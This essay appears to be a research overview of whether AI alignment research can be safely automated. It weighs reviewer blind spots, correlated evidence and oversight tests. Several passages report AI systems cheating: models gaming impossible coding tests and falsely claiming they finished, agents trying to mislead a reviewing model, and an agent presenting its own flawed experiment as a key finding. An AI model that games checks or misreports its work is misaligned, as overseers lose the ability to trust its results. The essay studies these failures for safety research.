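Scientists usually have time to correct their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory changed their minds, and the mistake harmed nobody. If an assessment of a powerful AI is too optimistic, the developer might discover the error only when the AI causes harm.

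So far developers have been able to correct their mistakes here too, by finding misbehaviour in one model and reducing it in the next. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. Their argument is about later models, and it depends on how far lessons from models that people can still correct will apply to the first model that people can't correct.

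### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Random mistakes would be a much smaller problem. If 25 reviewers each had an independent 70% chance of judging a paper correctly, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if they all held the same false belief about how AI systems work, adding reviewers wouldn't help.

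Choosing what to measure is one of these tasks. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful AI would do serious harm by giving it a real chance to, so they use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and must judge how relevant the results are. Engineers face a similar problem when they test a stent in a silicone tube, but they know a good deal about how silicone differs from an artery.

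Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors in this kind of research to be harder to spot than human ones, mainly because developers train models on human approval. Suppose an AI's papers contain 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. They find 91 errors and miss 19. After more training on the reviewers' feedback, the AI makes 10 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones. The reviewers now find only 11 errors, about an eighth as many as before, so the work looks much better, but they still miss 19.

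AI may also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can also produce papers faster than people can read them carefully.

Bowkis and colleagues cite worrying results from current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished the task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models often produce misleading work when they are stuck. They are weaker evidence that models make errors nobody notices, since the testers noticed these. Undetected errors are hard to count, and Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how common they are.

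### Ten studies that weigh little more than one

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail.

As an invented example, suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being misaligned. An aligned model passes all ten studies, and a misaligned one has a one-in-three chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, a misaligned model has a (1/3)^10 chance of passing all ten, or about 1 in 59,000.

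Now suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 20% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a misaligned model passes every study. If it is right, a misaligned model passes each one with a probability of 1/6. A single study is exactly as informative as before, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 1/3. But the chance that a misaligned model passes n studies is now

0.2 + 0.8 × (1/6)^n,

which never falls below 20%, however many studies there are.

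| Studies passed | Chance of misalignment if the studies are independent | Chance of misalignment if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 10% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.002% | 17% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 17% |

The first study halves the risk, and the next nine together lower it by only about 8 percentage points, to 17%. One further study that did not rely on the assumption would lower it to about 6%, even if a third of misaligned models passed that study too. Someone who wants better evidence should therefore look for a different kind of study before repeating the same kind.

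Accounting for an assumption that several studies share is easy when people know what it is and how likely it is to be wrong. In practice, they may not have noticed the assumption, or may have no idea how likely it is to be wrong. Studies by copies of one AI have more in common than studies by different people, because the copies share their training as well as their methods. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from safety engineering that map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These should help with known connections, but people still have to identify the others.

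### AI researchers and ten known failures

Anthropic published an experiment in August 2026 that avoided much of this difficulty by choosing problems with a measurable score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, picked ten failures that already had benchmarks, including deception, inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and sycophancy, which here meant giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

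For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see one another's results and kept going for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to train on benchmark questions or copy a stronger model's behaviour.

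The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. If a method achieves 40% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and 5% on a third, the ordinary average is about 28%, but the geometric mean is 20%. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

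The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, their top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains persisted. The methods also did better than no training in almost all the automated audits, in which another AI tried to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. But the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark.

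For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures:

| | Human researchers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Failures covered | 7 | 10 |
| Time | Up to 8 hours to develop an idea | Up to 48 hours per run |
| Attempts | 30 ideas in total, with no chance to revise them after testing | About 150 scored methods behind each winning result |
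| Cost per hour | $150 per person | About $4 per agent |

The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't learn from their results. They also point out that picking the best of about 150 noisy scores exaggerates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise followed a bell curve, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

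In another test, 30 runs that began from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That seems right for problems where the agents can soon see from a score which ideas work. The result is weak evidence about problems without a score, where choosing a direction is much of the difficulty.

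Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved methods before training. Opus 4.8 was that reviewer and also confirmed the suspected cases afterwards, so the 2.4% covers only cheating that another copy of the same model recognised. Bowkis and colleagues worry that copies of a model may miss the same problems in this way. None of the known cheating produced a reported result.

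One part of the experiment more closely resembled aligning a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which is slightly stronger on a general capability index (158 against 156). After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% for alignment in the automated audits, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent was optimising its score on those audits, so they were no longer the independent check they had been in the main experiment. The two-point capability gap is also much smaller than the gap between people and a system far more capable than they are.

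In the edition on Anthropic's website, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the paper, they more carefully describe the benchmarks as proxies for misbehaviour in real use. People chose the benchmarks, and language models grade the answers on some of them. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and that their results may not apply to open-ended research. A new or very rare failure may have no benchmark for the AI agents to optimise.

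### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Developers could train AIs to do research on tasks with clear answers and hope that the skill extends to tasks without them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, when people need it to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The two tasks are related, and good predictions may require a real understanding of how models behave. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the AI may only learn to predict the results of bad tests.

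A study from November 2025 measured something simpler, which is whether training on easy questions helps with hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used results from thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty of questions in six datasets. They borrowed a formula from educational testing, in which a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with a probability of

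1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If the question is two units harder, the chance falls to about 12%.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels and less on more distant ones, where the models sometimes did worse than they had without the extra training. This happened in both directions, so training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

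These models had at most 14 billion parameters, and each learned from a narrow set of examples. Earlier studies reached mixed conclusions, and one found that training on easy questions worked almost as well as training on hard ones. Much stronger models have since gone from solved mathematical problems to famous open ones, so a large jump in difficulty is possible, at least where a program can check the answer. The study is better evidence against assuming that skill will carry over than for a limit on what AI can do.

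The method gives testers of language models a scale of difficulty they otherwise lack. But it can place a question on that scale only after many models have answered it and someone has marked the answers. Human impressions of difficulty are a poor substitute. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated moderately with difficulty for models in one set of mathematics problems (0.49) and not at all in another (−0.08). So nobody can say how many levels of difficulty separate today's benchmarks from the problem of aligning a system more capable than people.

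Benchmark results can be a poor guide to performance even on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a November test of six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. People at Epoch graded the results by the standard they expect of employees, and no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

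The exact gap may not mean much. An earlier round in October used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). With 11 tasks, two that one model did perfectly and the other failed completely would produce an 18-point gap. Still, someone choosing between the two models by their index scores would have had no warning of any difference.

The kinds of mistakes models make are more relevant to alignment research than the averages. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, and a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it. In November,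 Hong found that models preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on AI to review AI research.

### Starting with research that people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. In the 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he proposes first automating the research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Science has a good record of settling questions this way, but people are much worse at settling questions they can only think and argue about, such as those in philosophy or futurism. Some alignment research is of this second kind. Carlsmith would use the AIs doing the checkable research to make this other research easier to evaluate before automating it too.

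For example, they could run large numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people evaluate work that they couldn't evaluate alone. An AI might divide a hard question into smaller ones, or two AIs might debate a claim in front of a human judge. The experimenters could also study how models behave in unfamiliar situations and what happens inside them. This approach starts with advice that people can check by proof or experiment, then moves towards advice that they can assess only by judgement. It resembles NASA's advice to extend a model's validated range with further tests.

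Carlsmith wants AI that does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Such research should be easier to evaluate than the work of a system far beyond them. He doesn't claim that oversight methods will be enough. He suggests that a large team of untrained people probably couldn't evaluate a new string theory paper, even if they divided it into small parts and listened to AIs debate it.

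Bowkis and colleagues' argument raises two difficulties for this plan. Even experimental research requires many judgement calls, such as which behaviour to look for and how to interpret an odd result. People also need a safety assessment before they rely on the first automated researchers, not only at the end. Carlsmith agrees that such an assessment depends partly on judgement. He hopes it won't require so much new thinking that people need AI to do it, but acknowledges that it might.

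Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Leike was nervous in early 2025, when models that learned by trial and error often cheated or lied. In automated audits, the models Anthropic released that autumn behaved much better than its May models, and OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time. Fairly simple changes to the training data often worked. One kind of misbehaviour by agents fell to almost zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

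Leike thinks researchers need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Because this is their own field, they should be able to read and understand what such a model does. Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 have passed the research brainstorming interview that Anthropic's alignment team uses. But as with medical exams, an interview that works for people may be less informative about an AI.

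Much alignment research also has a measurable score, in Leike's view. One such score is the "performance gap recovered", which researchers use when a weak supervisor trains a stronger model. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the stronger model would reach 90% if it learned from correct answers. If it reaches 81% by learning from the supervisor's answers, it has recovered

(81 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 70%

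of the gap. This is useful for comparing methods, but researchers can calculate it only when they have the correct answers. It can't show how much of the gap a method would recover on a question that nobody can answer.

Leike describes aligning current models as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce. Leike also acknowledges that Anthropic's researchers spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. Leike's suggestions for getting around this include having models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results several times. Replication would catch chance results, but if the same model repeats the work with the same mistaken assumption, it will probably get the same wrong result.

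A commenter on the essay raises a similar objection. Human science can correct itself because different groups make different mistakes, but a field that relies on one model, or a few closely related ones, loses much of that protection. The commenter adds that small judgement calls run through all research, so nobody can isolate and check them all. Leike answered that people will continue to evaluate the important results for some time, and that most of the small calls don't matter much. This is plausible while people can follow the work, but less so as the volume grows. The training that makes models more persuasive also makes it harder to tell which calls matter.

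*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), another overview of the field, agrees that more capable models have become better aligned but concludes that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes. Both judgements can be right, because a record of each model behaving better than the last is good evidence about the next similar model but much weaker evidence about a model whose work people can no longer follow. Developers may also have little time to adjust. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

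### Questions that experts can judge and supervisors can't

Nobody can yet score AI advice on aligning a superintelligence, but researchers can put people in a similar position to those who would have to judge it. Bowkis and colleagues propose using questions whose answers are easy for experts to judge but hard for everyone else. Non-experts would evaluate an AI's answers with the help of an oversight method, such as a debate between two AIs. Experts would then identify which answers were right.

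Doctors, for example, could prepare 200 answers to difficult medical questions, half of them wrong. Suppose people without medical training accept all 100 correct answers and 80 of the wrong ones, so that 44% of the answers they accept are wrong. If a debate reduces the wrong answers they accept to 40, and they still accept all the correct ones, the share falls to 29%. The comparison measures the method as well as the AI, because it shows how often people who can't check answers directly accept wrong ones.

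An oversight method can be tested by checking whether it helps non-experts with questions that doctors find easy. If it doesn't, there is little reason to rely on it for questions that nobody can answer. Success is harder to interpret, because the gap between a layperson and a doctor may differ from the gap between a doctor and a superhuman AI. The test also can't detect mistakes that the experts share. For example, physicists in 1880 would probably have marked down an answer that denied the existence of the aether.

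Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research that people completed after a model's knowledge cutoff. Such projects contain real judgement calls, and researchers now know how they turned out. Testers could give an AI the notes and code from the middle of a project, let it continue the work, and compare its decisions with the original team's. As with other rediscovery tests, they would have to make sure the notes didn't already point to the answer.

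Another proposal is to have one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, also with AI help, tries to find them. This could give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose the first team plants 20 errors and the second finds 15 of them, along with 30 errors that nobody planted. If the second team catches the same 75% of both kinds, the papers originally contained about 40 real errors, and about 10 are still there. But if the real errors are harder to find than the planted ones, as Bowkis and colleagues expect when an AI has been trained on human approval, more than 10 remain.
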